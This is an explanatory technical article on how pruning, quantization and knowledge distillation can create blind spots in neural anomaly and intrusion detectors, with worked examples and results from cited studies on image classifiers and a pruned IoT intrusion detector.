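# How distillation and compression change what anomaly detectors miss

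## Anomaly detectors, compression, and how to measure a blind spot

An anomaly detector is a program that picks out unusual inputs, such as an attack in network traffic, a scratched part on a production line, or a particle collision that known physics does not explain. Most detectors today are neural networks, and a network that works well on a laboratory server is often too large or too slow for the machine that must run it. The first filter at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN, has about a microsecond to decide whether to keep a collision. A robot or an inspection camera has more time but little memory and power.

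Engineers therefore compress the network. They set weights to zero (pruning), store numbers with fewer bits (quantization), or train a small network to copy a large one (knowledge distillation). Then they usually compare the compressed model with the original by a single average, and deploy the compressed model if the average has barely changed. But the detector can catch a different set of anomalies even when the average stays the same. If the new misses are concentrated in one kind of input, the compressed detector has a blind spot, which is a kind of input that it should flag or identify but systematically does not.

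### From an input to an alarm

A detector maps each input $x$ to an anomaly score $f(x)$; a higher score means a more unusual input. The operator sets a threshold $\tau$, and the detector raises an alarm whenever $f(x) \geq \tau$. Recall is the share of true anomalies that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that do. Raising $\tau$ never increases either rate, so the operator usually chooses $\tau$ based on how many false alarms people can tolerate. For example, Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, report from talks with experts that anti-virus engines can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most about 1 in 10,000.

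An anomaly score can be computed in several ways. An autoencoder passes an input through a narrow bottleneck and reconstructs it, and the score is the reconstruction error. Pol, Govorkova and colleagues (2023) write this error as $\mathcal{L}(x, D(E(x)))$, for an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$, in *Knowledge Distillation for Anomaly Detection*. A model that estimates how probable each input is can use the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(x)$, as Abson, Canelli and colleagues (2026) do for particle collisions in *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection*. With an ordinary classifier, low confidence in the top class can serve as a high score. When a student network has learned to copy a teacher on normal inputs only, the distance between their outputs can be the score, because the student tends not to match the teacher on unfamiliar inputs.

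Some systems that engineers call anomaly detectors are supervised classifiers trained on labelled examples of known attacks or harms. These systems can also fail by detecting an attack but labelling it as the wrong type. Recall can also be calculated for each class, as the share of that class's inputs that the model labels correctly.

### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Pruning removes the smallest weights on the assumption that they matter little. The engineer picks a sparsity $s$, the share of weights to remove, then finds the cut-off that separates that share from the rest by absolute value and sets the weights below it to zero. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, writes the two common versions with a quantile function $Q_s$. Per-layer pruning uses a separate cut-off for each layer $l$, $c_l = Q_s(|W_l|)$, while global pruning uses one cut-off for the whole network, $c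 = Q_s(|W|)$.

The choice between a per-layer and a global rule affects how many weights each layer keeps. Suppose one layer has weights of size 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, another has 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and half are to be removed. The per-layer rule keeps two weights in each layer. The global rule keeps 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which leaves three weights in the first layer and one in the second. At higher sparsity, a global cut-off can empty a layer altogether. The per-layer rule can fail in very small layers, where keeping a fixed fraction leaves only a handful of weights. Biswas traces the collapse of a pruned intrusion detector to this problem. Engineers normally train the network a little further after pruning so that the surviving weights can adjust. They may also prune gradually, along the curve $s_t = s_f\,(1-(1-t/T)^3)$, where $s_f$ is the final sparsity and $T$ here is the last step.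 With a target of 80%, this schedule removes 70% of the weights by the halfway point.

Quantization rounds numbers to a grid. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeZSAD*, give the standard formulas for a tensor (an array of numbers inside the network) whose values run from $a$ to $b$, stored on the integers 0 to $K$:

$$\alpha = \frac{b-a}{K}, \qquad z = \mathrm{round}(-a/\alpha), \qquad q = \mathrm{clip}(\mathrm{round}(v/\alpha)+z,\ 0,\ K), \qquad \hat v = \alpha\,(q-z)$$

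Here $\alpha$ is the step, $z$ is the integer that stands for zero, and $\hat v$ is the value the network uses in place of $v$. With 4 bits, $K = 15$. If the range runs from −0.5 to 1.0, the step is 0.1 and $z$ is 5. The values 0.31 and 0.34 both become 0.3. The value 1.3 is outside the range, so it becomes 1.0. Inside the range, the error never exceeds half a step, or 0.05.

If a few extreme values stretched the range to run from −3 to 6, the step would grow to 0.6, and 0.34 and 0.25, which are close, would round to 0.6 and 0. Cho and colleagues found overly wide ranges in a real defect detector. In each of its 24 blocks, one group of tensors had inherited its range from a larger neighbour, and that range was 2.4 to 36 times as wide as necessary, with a median of 8.5.

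Post-training quantization applies the grid to a finished network, usually after a calibration step that uses sample inputs to set the ranges. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training, so that the network can learn weights for which rounding does less harm. *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2024) also describes a dynamic variant, which rounds the weights in advance but calculates the ranges of the activations (the intermediate values) as each input arrives.

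In distillation the small network has weights of its own and learns from the large one's outputs. For classifiers the usual loss goes back to work by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean in 2015. Both networks produce raw outputs $z_i$, one for each class, and a temperature $T$ controls how sharply these turn into probabilities: $p_i(T) = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$. With $p$ for the teacher, $q$ for the student and $y$ for the true label, the student minimizes

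$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\,q(1)) \;+\; \lambda\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p(T)\,\|\,q(T))$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, which penalizes wrong labels. The second, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when student and teacher give identical probabilities. The mixing weight $\lambda$ sets how much each term counts, and the factor $T^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients that a high temperature produces.

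Suppose the teacher's raw outputs for normal traffic, a port scan and password guessing are 4, 1 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the student learns little beyond which class is most likely. At $T=4$ they are 54%, 26% and 20%, so the student also learns how the teacher ranks the unlikely classes.

A detector trained without labels has no class probabilities for a student to match, so the student can learn the anomaly score directly. Pol and colleagues train a small network $g$ so that $g(x)$ approximates the teacher's reconstruction error. They point out that normal training data contain very few inputs with high scores, so the student has the fewest examples in the range that triggers alarms. One of their remedies is to train the student on images from an unrelated dataset as well, which on average brought its scores on anomalies closer to the teacher's.

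Compression does not always make a detector worse. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) describes how quantization affects the confidence of vision-language models, which relate images to text. At full precision, the gap between average confidence on familiar and unfamiliar inputs was 1.29. Careful 8-bit quantization widened the gap to 1.53, while aggressive quantization lowered confidence on both groups until they overlapped.

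### Lost and gained detections

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 anomalies. The original model catches 900 of them and the compressed model 895. A lost detection is an anomaly that the original catches and the compressed model misses; a gained detection is the reverse. The totals are consistent with 5 losses and no gains, and they are equally consistent with this:

| | Compressed model catches | Compressed model misses | Total |
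|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model catches** | 840 | 60 (lost) | 900 |
| **Original model misses** | 55 (gained) | 45 | 100 |
| **Total** | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

Recall falls from 90.0% to 89.5%, but 60 of the 900 anomalies caught earlier (6.7%) are now missed, and 55 that were missed earlier are now caught. In total, the result changes for 115 anomalies, 23 times the net difference of 5.

Cancellation on this scale is common in compressed language models, where researchers have counted it most thoroughly. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six quantization schemes with a 16-bit baseline on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, changes they call flips. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected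 1,707 pairings of a compressed model with a benchmark and found that the median share of changed items was about five times the median change in accuracy. Accuracy was exactly the same before and after compression in 145 of the pairings, but in 128 of those the original and compressed models got different items right.

Cho and colleagues counted the defects that an anomaly detector stopped catching after quantization. On a benchmark of photographed industrial products, the floating-point version caught 986 defects, and a quantized version missed 38 of these (3.9%). The quantized version's AUROC, a standard average explained below, was only 0.12 points lower. Some of the 38 misses reflect a stricter alarm threshold and need not mean a worse detector, since the quantized version also raised fewer false alarms on the test images (7.6%, against 10 to 11% for the floating-point versions). Giving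 the badly scaled tensors their own ranges reduced the misses from 38 to 4.

The number of anomalies a compressed detector newly catches can come close to the number it newly misses, partly because of the margin, the distance between an input's score and the threshold. Compression shifts every score a little. An anomaly that scored well above the threshold is still detected, but one that barely cleared it may be missed, and one just below it may now be caught. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured the corresponding quantity in language models, the gap between the two most likely next words. In the copies where she checked the direction of the shift, compression narrowed the gap about as often as it widened it (the median share of narrowing shifts was 0.504). For small shifts, she approximates the rate of changed decisions as $\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta|/2$,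 where $\rho(0)$ is the density of cases right at the boundary and $\mathbb{E}|\Delta|$ is the average size of the shift. The formula divides by two because only shifts towards the boundary can change a decision.

The rest of the explanation, from Dutta and colleagues, is that wrong answers have smaller margins than right ones and so change more easily. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 4-bit quantization changed 13.2% of the wrong answers on one benchmark and only 5.0% of the right ones. Nearly as many answers can therefore go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, even when far fewer were wrong to begin with. The same seems likely to hold for detectors, though these experiments did not test it. If it does, a good part of any list of lost detections will be borderline cases with nothing else in common, and evidence of a blind spot would have to be losses beyond those.

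### A fair comparison

Compression can shift the whole scale of anomaly scores, so a comparison of the original and compressed models starts with their thresholds. *Hardware-Aware Tensor Networks for Real-Time Quantum-Inspired Anomaly Detection at Particle Colliders* (2026) reports that quantization broadened the distribution of scores, shortened its long tails and shifted its median, so the anomaly score needed recalibration. If every score drops by 2 and the threshold stays the same, the model misses all anomalies that used to exceed the threshold by less than 2, even though it ranks its inputs exactly as before. Resetting the threshold recovers these detections. The evaluator therefore fixes a false-positive rate, runs both models on the same held-out normal inputs, and gives each model the threshold that produces that rate.

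Setting a threshold for a low false-positive rate takes a lot of normal data. Abson and colleagues tested on two million ordinary collisions, and at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only about 20 exceed the threshold. A count of 20 typically varies by four or five through chance, so the true rate could easily be a fifth higher or lower than intended. The normal data must also resemble the inputs the detector will receive in use. Cho and colleagues set each threshold on 608 normal images from a separate dataset, where every version flagged exactly 30, but the false-positive rates still differed between versions on the test images.

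After matching the thresholds, the evaluator lists the lost detections and sorts them by anomaly type. Suppose the 1,000 anomalies in the example fall into ten types of 100, and the original detector catches 90 of each. Six losses in each type would look random. But the same totals could also arise if 50 of the 60 losses were in one type and all 55 gains were in the others. Recall on that one type would then drop from 90% to 40%, while overall recall would still be 89.5%.

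A standard significance test will not reveal this. McNemar's test asks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would allow, and for 60 against 55 its statistic is 0.22, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Singh adds that failing to find a difference does not establish that two models are equivalent. To show that overall recall has changed by less than a chosen margin $m$, he calculates the number of items needed as

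$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

where $p_d$ is the share of items on which the models differ, and the constants correspond to a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero. In the example $p_d$ is 0.115, so a margin of 2 points calls for about 1,780 anomalies, and the test set has 1,000. A claim about a single type needs a comparable number of anomalies of that type. And a count by type can cover only the types that somebody put into the test set. Škvára and colleagues found that performance measures become uninformative when the anomalies used for validation differ in their statistical properties from those that come later.

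The last step is to control for chance. Two copies of the original model trained from different random starting points, or seeds, will disagree with each other even without compression. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) calls the expected disagreement churn and shows that it cannot exceed the sum of the two models' error rates. That bound is loose, because two detectors that each miss 100 of the 1,000 anomalies may miss the same 100 or a completely different 100, so their churn can be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Measuring it requires a second training run.

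If the second original model also misses about 60 of the 900 anomalies the first one caught, then a loss of 60 is no more than the operator would have accepted from any retraining. If it misses 20, compression has probably had an effect beyond that of retraining. The comparison should also be made for each type of anomaly, because the total can look normal even when the losses are concentrated in a few types. Biswas builds such a control into his definition of a damaged class. Pruning must lower the class's recall by at least 10 points, and the drop must be more than twice the standard deviation of that recall among unpruned models trained from different seeds. Both conditions must hold in at least three of five independently trained models. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, train 30 networks at each level of pruning to look for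 images on which the most common answer changes.

The seed control suits a distilled student because the student usually starts from random weights too. It is rather lenient for pruned and quantized models, which inherit the original's weights and should agree with it more closely than a model retrained from a different seed would. A pruned detector that only matches the control therefore differs from the original as much as a fully retrained model does. Quantization also introduces some randomness through the sample of inputs used for calibration. Singh compared two popular quantization methods in eight settings and found that changing the calibration sample could reverse their ranking in five of them.

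### AUROC at very low false-positive rates

Most papers on anomaly detectors report an average called the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. The AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it weights every false-positive rate between 0 and 1 equally, including the vast majority at which no one would run a detector. The LHC, for example, produces 40 million collisions a second, so a false-positive rate of 1% would mean 400,000 false alarms every second, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 400. But a detector could lose all its recall at rates below 1 in 100,000 and its AUROC would fall by at most 0.001 percentage points, because that range is such a small part of the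 curve.

Signals with similar AUROC can differ widely in recall at a low false-positive rate. Abson and colleagues' uncompressed model has an AUROC of 90.8% on one simulated signal and 89.4% on another, but at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 it catches 4.07% of the first and 0.05% of the second. *Autoencoders on FPGAs for real-time, unsupervised new physics detection at 40 MHz* (2021) includes a similar pair for a 4-bit detector, with an AUROC of 96% for both signals but recall of 5.96% for one and 0.10% for the other.

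Compressing a model can affect its AUROC and its recall at a low false-positive rate differently. In *Classical Hardware Acceleration of Quantum Autoencoders for Real-Time Anomaly Detection*, Ge, Addepalli and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of bits in a collision detector step by step. At low precision, many normal events received exactly the same score. This left the overall ranking, and so the AUROC, about the same or slightly better, but substantially changed recall at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, because that recall depends entirely on the few highest-scoring normal events. Ties also make it harder to match thresholds, since moving the threshold past a block of identical scores changes the false-positive rate in one jump.

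Cho and colleagues saw a milder version of this in factory images. On one dataset, quantization lowered pixel-level AUROC by only 0.13 points, but it lowered a measure of how well the detector covers each defect, restricted to false-positive rates of at most 5%, by 2.6 points.

AUROC can degrade before recall does. In the tensor-network study, AUROC began to degrade below 22 bits, whereas recall at the operating point held until 16. Recall at a very low false-positive rate is also noisy. When Abson and colleagues retrained their model with other seeds, the AUROC for the first of their two signals varied by 0.17 points around 90.8%, but the recall of 4.07% varied by 1.25 points, almost a third of its value. A compressed model that caught 3% of that signal would still be within the range that retraining alone produces.

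## Pruned image classifiers and the examples they get wrong

The worry that a steady average can hide damage from compression goes back largely to Hooker and colleagues, who pruned and quantized image classifiers in 2019. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list and trains on examples of every label, whereas an anomaly detector may have to react to something its training data never contained. The results therefore apply fairly directly to supervised detectors of known attacks, but only by analogy to detectors trained on normal data.

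### Images whose usual label changes

The experiments use three datasets: ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes; CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes; and CelebA, which has portraits of celebrities that the network sorts into blond and dark-haired. At each of several sparsities up to 90%, Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks from different random weights, pruning them gradually during training, and compared them with 30 unpruned networks. They also applied three kinds of post-training quantization.

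A pruning-identified exemplar is a test image whose most frequent label among the unpruned networks differs from its most frequent label among the pruned ones. Suppose 17 of 30 unpruned networks label a photograph "paddle" and 13 label it "canoe", while 14 of 30 pruned networks label it "paddle" and 16 label it "canoe". The photograph counts because its most frequent label has changed, even though each label's total changed by only three networks. The definition doesn't use the true label, so an engineer can apply it to unlabelled images. For the same reason, it doesn't distinguish correct answers lost after pruning from correct answers gained.

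A second measurement concerns whole classes. For each class the researchers subtracted overall accuracy from the class's recall, and tested at the 5% level whether this difference was the same in pruned and unpruned networks. The results for ImageNet were:

| Networks | Accuracy (%) | Classes with a significant shift | Images with a changed usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68 | – | – |
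| 30% sparsity | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10 | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by 4 points and the usual label changed for about 10% of the images. Some classes gained relative to the average and others lost, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain, so the losses were more concentrated.

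The smaller numbers in the table may largely reflect chance. A test at the 5% level, applied to 1,000 classes, produces about 50 significant results by chance. Rounding to 16 bits produced 58, and pruning at 30% produced 68. Chance seems to affect the image counts too, since 16-bit rounding barely alters a network and yet comes with 2,019 changed labels, more than pruning at 30%. If chance accounts for about 2,000 changes, pruning accounts for about 3,100 of the 5,136 at 90% sparsity. Comparing two groups of unpruned networks would show how many changes occur by chance, but the table doesn't include that comparison. *Lost in Pruning* (2021) includes a control of this kind by testing a separately trained unpruned network alongside the pruned networks and the ones they came from.

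Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization does less uneven harm than pruning, but the result depends on whether the networks are matched by size or by accuracy. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts their size to a quarter. The pruned networks closest to that size, at 70% sparsity, have 372 shifted classes, against 119 or 144 for the quantized networks. But fixed-point quantization and 30% pruning reached the same accuracy, 76.46%, and at that accuracy the quantized networks have more shifted classes, 119 against 68.

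The images whose labels changed under pruning were already hard for the unpruned networks. Those networks classified 76.8% of all ImageNet test images correctly, but only 39.8% of the images whose label changed at 90% sparsity. On CelebA, which has two possible labels, the corresponding figure was 50.4%, about chance. This is partly due to how the images were selected, since an image that the unpruned network finds nearly tied between labels changes label easily and is often misclassified already. On the ImageNet images whose label changed at only 30% sparsity, unpruned accuracy was even lower, at 26.2%. Heavier pruning thus changed the labels of images that the unpruned networks had more often classified correctly.

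To learn what such images look like, the researchers showed 1,230 ImageNet photographs to 85 volunteers, who did not know which ones had changed labels. The volunteers judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the changed images and 9% of the others. They saw several objects in 59% of the changed images and 40% of the others. They said that labeling the image required choosing between closely related classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, for 44% of the changed images and 9% of the others. Blur, overlaid text and similar flaws were about equally common in both groups (14%).

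The significance of these percentages for a detector depends on which classes are confused. A photograph of a canoe with a paddle in it could reasonably be labeled as either, so a network that switches between those labels is no worse. A switch between similar classes is more serious if they are two kinds of attack that call for different responses.

### When a detection survives compression

The near-ties in the image experiments suggest a general condition. As before, $f(x)$ is the original model's anomaly score and $\tau$ its threshold. Let $d(x)$ be the change that compression makes to the score of this particular input, and $\tau'$ the compressed model's threshold at the same false-positive rate. Compression loses a detection exactly when

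$$f(x) \geq \tau \quad \text{and} \quad f(x)+d(x) < \tau'.$$

If the original margin is $m(x) = f(x)-\tau$, the same condition is $0 \leq m(x) < (\tau'-\tau)-d(x)$. The right-hand side is how much further the input's score fell than the threshold did, so a drop common to all inputs cancels out.

Suppose a factory detector has a threshold of 10. Compression lowers the scores of normal parts by about 1, and the engineer resets the threshold to 9. Three defective parts then come down the line:

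| Defect | Original score | Change | Compressed score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint scratch | 10.3 | −1.5 | 8.8 | lost |
| Deep dent | 14.0 | −1.2 | 12.8 | still caught |
| Oil stain | 25.0 | −17.0 | 8.0 | lost |

The scratch had a margin of 0.3, and its score fell 0.5 further than the threshold. It is a borderline case that any retraining might lose. The dent had a margin of 4, and its score fell only 0.2 further than the threshold. The oil stain had the largest margin, 15, but its score fell 16 further than the threshold, which shows that a wide margin protects an input only if $d(x)$ is small for that input.

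Such a large drop can come from removing a single small weight. Suppose an intermediate value in the network stays between 0 and 1 on normal parts, reaches 80 on an oil stain, and enters the score with a weight of 0.2. Magnitude pruning sets that weight to zero because it is small. This lowers the score by at most 0.2 on normal parts, which further training can correct, but by 16 on the stain. If no training image shows an oil stain, the training loss doesn't measure that 16-point drop, so training doesn't adjust the remaining weights to correct it.

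The same holds for a distilled student, whose loss penalizes disagreement with the teacher only on the inputs used for distillation. Training therefore keeps $d(x)$ small near the training data but does not constrain it elsewhere. It may still be small elsewhere, particularly in a pruned network that keeps most of the original's large weights. But a low average difference on normal validation data is not evidence of whether $d(x)$ is small or large on oil stains.

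Hooker and colleagues' tests on altered photographs fit this account. Pruning at 90% lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.7% to 72.6%, a relative loss of 5%. On images with impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, accuracy fell from 42.2% to 25.3%, a relative loss of 40%. When brightness was changed, the relative loss was 8%. The networks had not trained on any of these corrupted images. Still, the test does not isolate $d(x)$, because noise also brings images closer to a decision boundary, where an ordinary change is enough to alter the label.

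### Two accounts of unequal damage

Two papers from 2022 ask why pruning harms some classes or groups more than others. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, start from the increase in a group's average loss, which they call $R(a)$ for group $a$. With $\theta$ for the original weights and $\bar\theta$ for the pruned ones, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

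$$R(a) \;\leq\; \|g_a\|\,\|\bar\theta-\theta\| \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda(H_a)\,\|\bar\theta-\theta\|^2 \;+\; O(\|\bar\theta-\theta\|^3).$$

The gradient $g_a$ measures how steeply the group's loss changes as the weights move, and $\lambda(H_a)$, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, measures how sharply the loss curves. The distance $\|\bar\theta-\theta\|$ is the same for every group, so the bound differs between groups only because their gradients and curvatures differ. Ignoring the last term, if pruning moves the weights by 0.5, the bound is 0.30 for a group with a gradient norm of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, and 1.20 for a group with a gradient norm of 0.9 and a curvature of 6.

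Smaller groups tend to have larger gradients. The total gradient is zero at the end of training, so if there are two groups, their average gradients, weighted by group size, must cancel. With 900 examples of common traffic and 100 of a rare attack, the gradient norm for the rare attack is nine times that for the common traffic.

Curvature is related to the margin. For a two-class network that gives an input probability $p$, Tran and colleagues bound the curvature by an average in which one term is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 on the decision boundary ($p=0.5$) and about 0.05 at $p=0.95$. The other term grows with the network's error. A group that is close to the boundary, or that the network often gets wrong, can therefore have a high curvature and a high bound.

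A test of the theory used UTKFace, a set of face photographs, and a network that classifies ethnicity. Accuracy on the largest group, 42% of the data, held steady under pruning and even rose at high sparsity. The smallest group, 7% of the data, had lower accuracy and larger gradients from the start, and its accuracy dropped sharply under pruning. In a further experiment, repeating one group's examples up to 20 times in the training data reduced that group's gradient norm, as the theory predicts.

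The theorem gives an upper bound, so the loss can be small even when the bound is high, and the expansion is most accurate when pruning changes the weights only slightly. A more basic problem for anomaly detection is that the argument about group sizes doesn't limit the gradient of a kind of anomaly absent from the training data, because that kind adds nothing to the total gradient. The theory therefore explains losses like the faint scratch better than losses like the oil stain.

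Class size cannot be the whole explanation, because pruning also has unequal effects on balanced data. Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, measured this on four image datasets with equal or nearly equal classes, training 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture. For class $c$, with recall $R^c$ and overall accuracy $A$, they define a normalized recall balance

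$$\bar B^c = \frac{R^c - A}{A}$$

and divide its value after pruning by its value before. A ratio above 1 means that a weak class has become relatively weaker, or a strong one relatively stronger. In their example, accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, one class from 90% to 70% and the other from 70% to 50%. The balance goes from ±1/8 to ±1/6, so the ratio is 4/3 for both classes.

They summarize each network by the slope of a line fitted through all its classes. At high sparsity the slope was above 1, reaching about 1.46 for one 32-layer network pruned to 95% sparsity on CIFAR-10. It rose further with sparsity and tended to be higher for harder datasets and smaller networks. At low sparsity the slope was below 1, so light pruning made the classes more equal, and it often improved accuracy.

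One objection is that this result is partly an artifact of the measure. In the example, the gap between the classes is 20 points before and after pruning, and the ratio exceeds 1 only because accuracy, the denominator, has fallen. Good and colleagues answer that removing weights at random also lowers accuracy, yet gave slopes below 1 at every sparsity. Falling accuracy alone is therefore not enough to raise the slope. But the comparison does not show how much of a slope of 1.46 comes from the denominator, because random pruning may disrupt the classifier so badly that its strong classes do not stay strong.

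### Lost capacity or the pruning recipe

Hooker and colleagues suggest that a network uses much of its excess capacity on atypical examples, so removing weights removes the ability to handle them. If so, a smaller network will unavoidably lose more accuracy on some examples than on others. Alternatively, much of this unevenness may come from how the engineer chose which weights to remove and trained the rest, in which case a better method would avoid it.

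Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, also used CelebA, but they pruned globally, where Hooker and colleagues had pruned per layer, and trained for longer. Most of their networks predicted 40 attributes of a face at once. Average accuracy rose from 90.4% without pruning to 91.0% at 90% sparsity and 91.5% at 99%. Bias with respect to sex, age and other categories increased little up to about 90 or 95% sparsity, but increased clearly beyond that. They attribute these results to global pruning and longer training, but because they changed both together, their separate effects can't be determined from this experiment.

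Iofinova and colleagues also measure bias in a way that can miss changed labels. They compare the make-up of the people to whom the network assigns an attribute with the make-up of those who have it. If 60% of the people with the attribute are men, and 70% of those the network picks are men, the bias is 10 percentage points. A pruned network that picks different men and different women in the same proportions gets the same score as before, however many answers have changed. They did find changed labels in their networks, mostly on images about which the unpruned networks had been unsure. Pruning can therefore change many answers while adding little bias, and someone looking for lost detections would care about the changed answers.

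Part of the bias came from where the decision thresholds were set. The unpruned networks predicted the rarer value of an attribute 90% as often as it occurred, and networks at 99.5% sparsity only 81% as often. Resetting one threshold per attribute on validation data, without using information about sex or age, removed almost all the bias at sparsities up to 90%. An anomaly detector whose alarms are rare could similarly raise fewer of them after compression, and setting its threshold to match the original detector's false-positive rate would correct this.

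The effect of pruning also depended on how the network learned the task. When Iofinova and colleagues trained a network on a single attribute, pruning added almost no bias with respect to sex, but the unpruned network was already about as biased as one trained on 40 attributes and pruned to 99.5% sparsity. Tran and colleagues' own tests include a case where more pruning did not widen the accuracy gap between groups. In a small network without any correction, the gap between the best and worst age groups was 17.9 points at 30% sparsity and 13.4 at 90%.

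The evidence is good for both explanations. For capacity, Good and colleagues found more distortion in smaller networks when they pruned heavily with the same method, and bias still grew at extreme sparsity under Iofinova and colleagues' better recipe. The evidence for the recipe comes from a comparison in which Good and colleagues changed the rule for choosing weights but kept the sparsity fixed. Networks usually train with weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero and skews estimates of how much the loss depends on a weight. The new rule subtracts this penalty before ranking the weights. At high sparsity, it gave less distortion than the standard rules. Good and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was small, but lost capacity cannot explain it because the same number of weights remained.

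The two explanations can contribute in different proportions in different networks. Biswas attributes most of the damage in one pruned intrusion detector to the recipe, and points out that the large image networks in the earlier studies lack the tiny first layer that made his detector vulnerable.

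## A pruned intrusion detector for connected devices

The detector that Biswas pruned monitors the network traffic of connected devices such as cameras and sensors. It classifies each traffic record as normal or as one of 33 kinds of attack. Because it is a supervised classifier, every kind of attack in the test also appeared in training. A blind spot here is therefore a known attack that the pruned network no longer recognizes.

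Biswas is the only author of the study, a September 2026 preprint with public code. He set pass criteria for his experiments before running them and reports which criteria they failed. His main claim is that most of the damage came from how the pruning was spread across the layers, and that an engineer can repair much of it without changing any weights.

### A higher score for a worse detector

Biswas used the benchmark that Neto, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) introduced in *CICIoT2023*. According to *Emulation-Based Dataset EmuIoT-VT for NIDS in IoT Systems*, it comes from a laboratory with 105 real devices, and only 2.4% of its 46.7 million records are normal traffic. Biswas used a sample of about 3.7 million records, each with 39 numerical features. Neighbouring records from one capture are nearly identical, so a random split would have put near-copies of the training records into the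 test set. He instead trained on the first 70% of each capture and used the later records for validation and testing.

The detector is a small convolutional network. Its first layer slides 64 filters along the list of features, each with three weights, for a total of 192. The second layer has 24,576 weights and the output layer has 4,352. Biswas removed the smallest 80% of the weights in each layer separately, then trained the remaining weights for eight more passes through the data. He did this with five networks trained from different seeds.

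His main measure is macro-F1. For a class $c$, let $r_c$ be its recall and $P_c$ its precision, the share of records labelled $c$ that really belong to $c$. Then

$$F1_c = \frac{2P_c r_c}{P_c + r_c}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{34}\sum_c F1_c.$$

Macro-F1 weights every class equally, so a rare attack has as much influence as a common one. Averaged over the five networks, pruning lowered macro-F1 from 0.542 to 0.271, and in 17 of the 34 classes recall fell enough to meet Biswas's definition of damage. The pruned networks varied widely, scoring from 0.009 to 0.405, while the unpruned networks all scored between 0.536 and 0.550.

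The losses also varied by class. Recall fell by an average of 82 points on one flood of traffic from devices infected with the Mirai malware, 73 on a single-source flood of web requests, and 0.1 on a flood of packets that close connections.

Overall accuracy dropped from 70.8% to 55.2%, and these figures appear to come from one of the five networks. A drop that large would worry most engineers, though it wouldn't show which attacks the network could no longer identify. But many evaluations of intrusion detectors measure only how well the detector separates attacks from normal traffic, and by that measure the pruned network did slightly better. Biswas reports the F1 for attacks for only one network, where it rose from 0.969 to 0.972.

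That network's error rates imply that normal traffic made up between 5 and 6% of the test records. Out of every 1,000 records, then, about 944 were attacks and 56 were normal, and the errors were roughly these:

| Per 1,000 test records (single network) | Unpruned | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks labelled as normal traffic | 41 | 8 |
| Normal records labelled as attacks | 18 | 46 |
| Attacks labelled as the wrong attack | 234 | 394 |

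The binary score counts only the errors in the first two rows. These fell from 59 to 54, so the score rose, even though the pruned network now flagged 82% of normal traffic. Balanced accuracy, which weights attacks and normal traffic equally, fell from 0.818 to 0.585 and would have revealed the false alarms. No binary measure can capture the errors in the third row.

### Thirty-eight weights in the first layer

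Removing 80% of the convolutional network's weights left 5,823 and lowered its macro-F1 by 0.271, but the number of weights left cannot be the whole explanation for that loss. Biswas tested this by pruning two other architectures until they had about as few weights. A multilayer perceptron, whose first layer connects every feature to every unit, lost only 0.013 of macro-F1 with 5,145 weights left and 0.022 with 3,007, and no class was damaged in either case. A transformer with 3,987 weights left lost 0.096 and had eight damaged classes, but its loss was still far smaller than the convolutional network's, even though it had fewer weights left.

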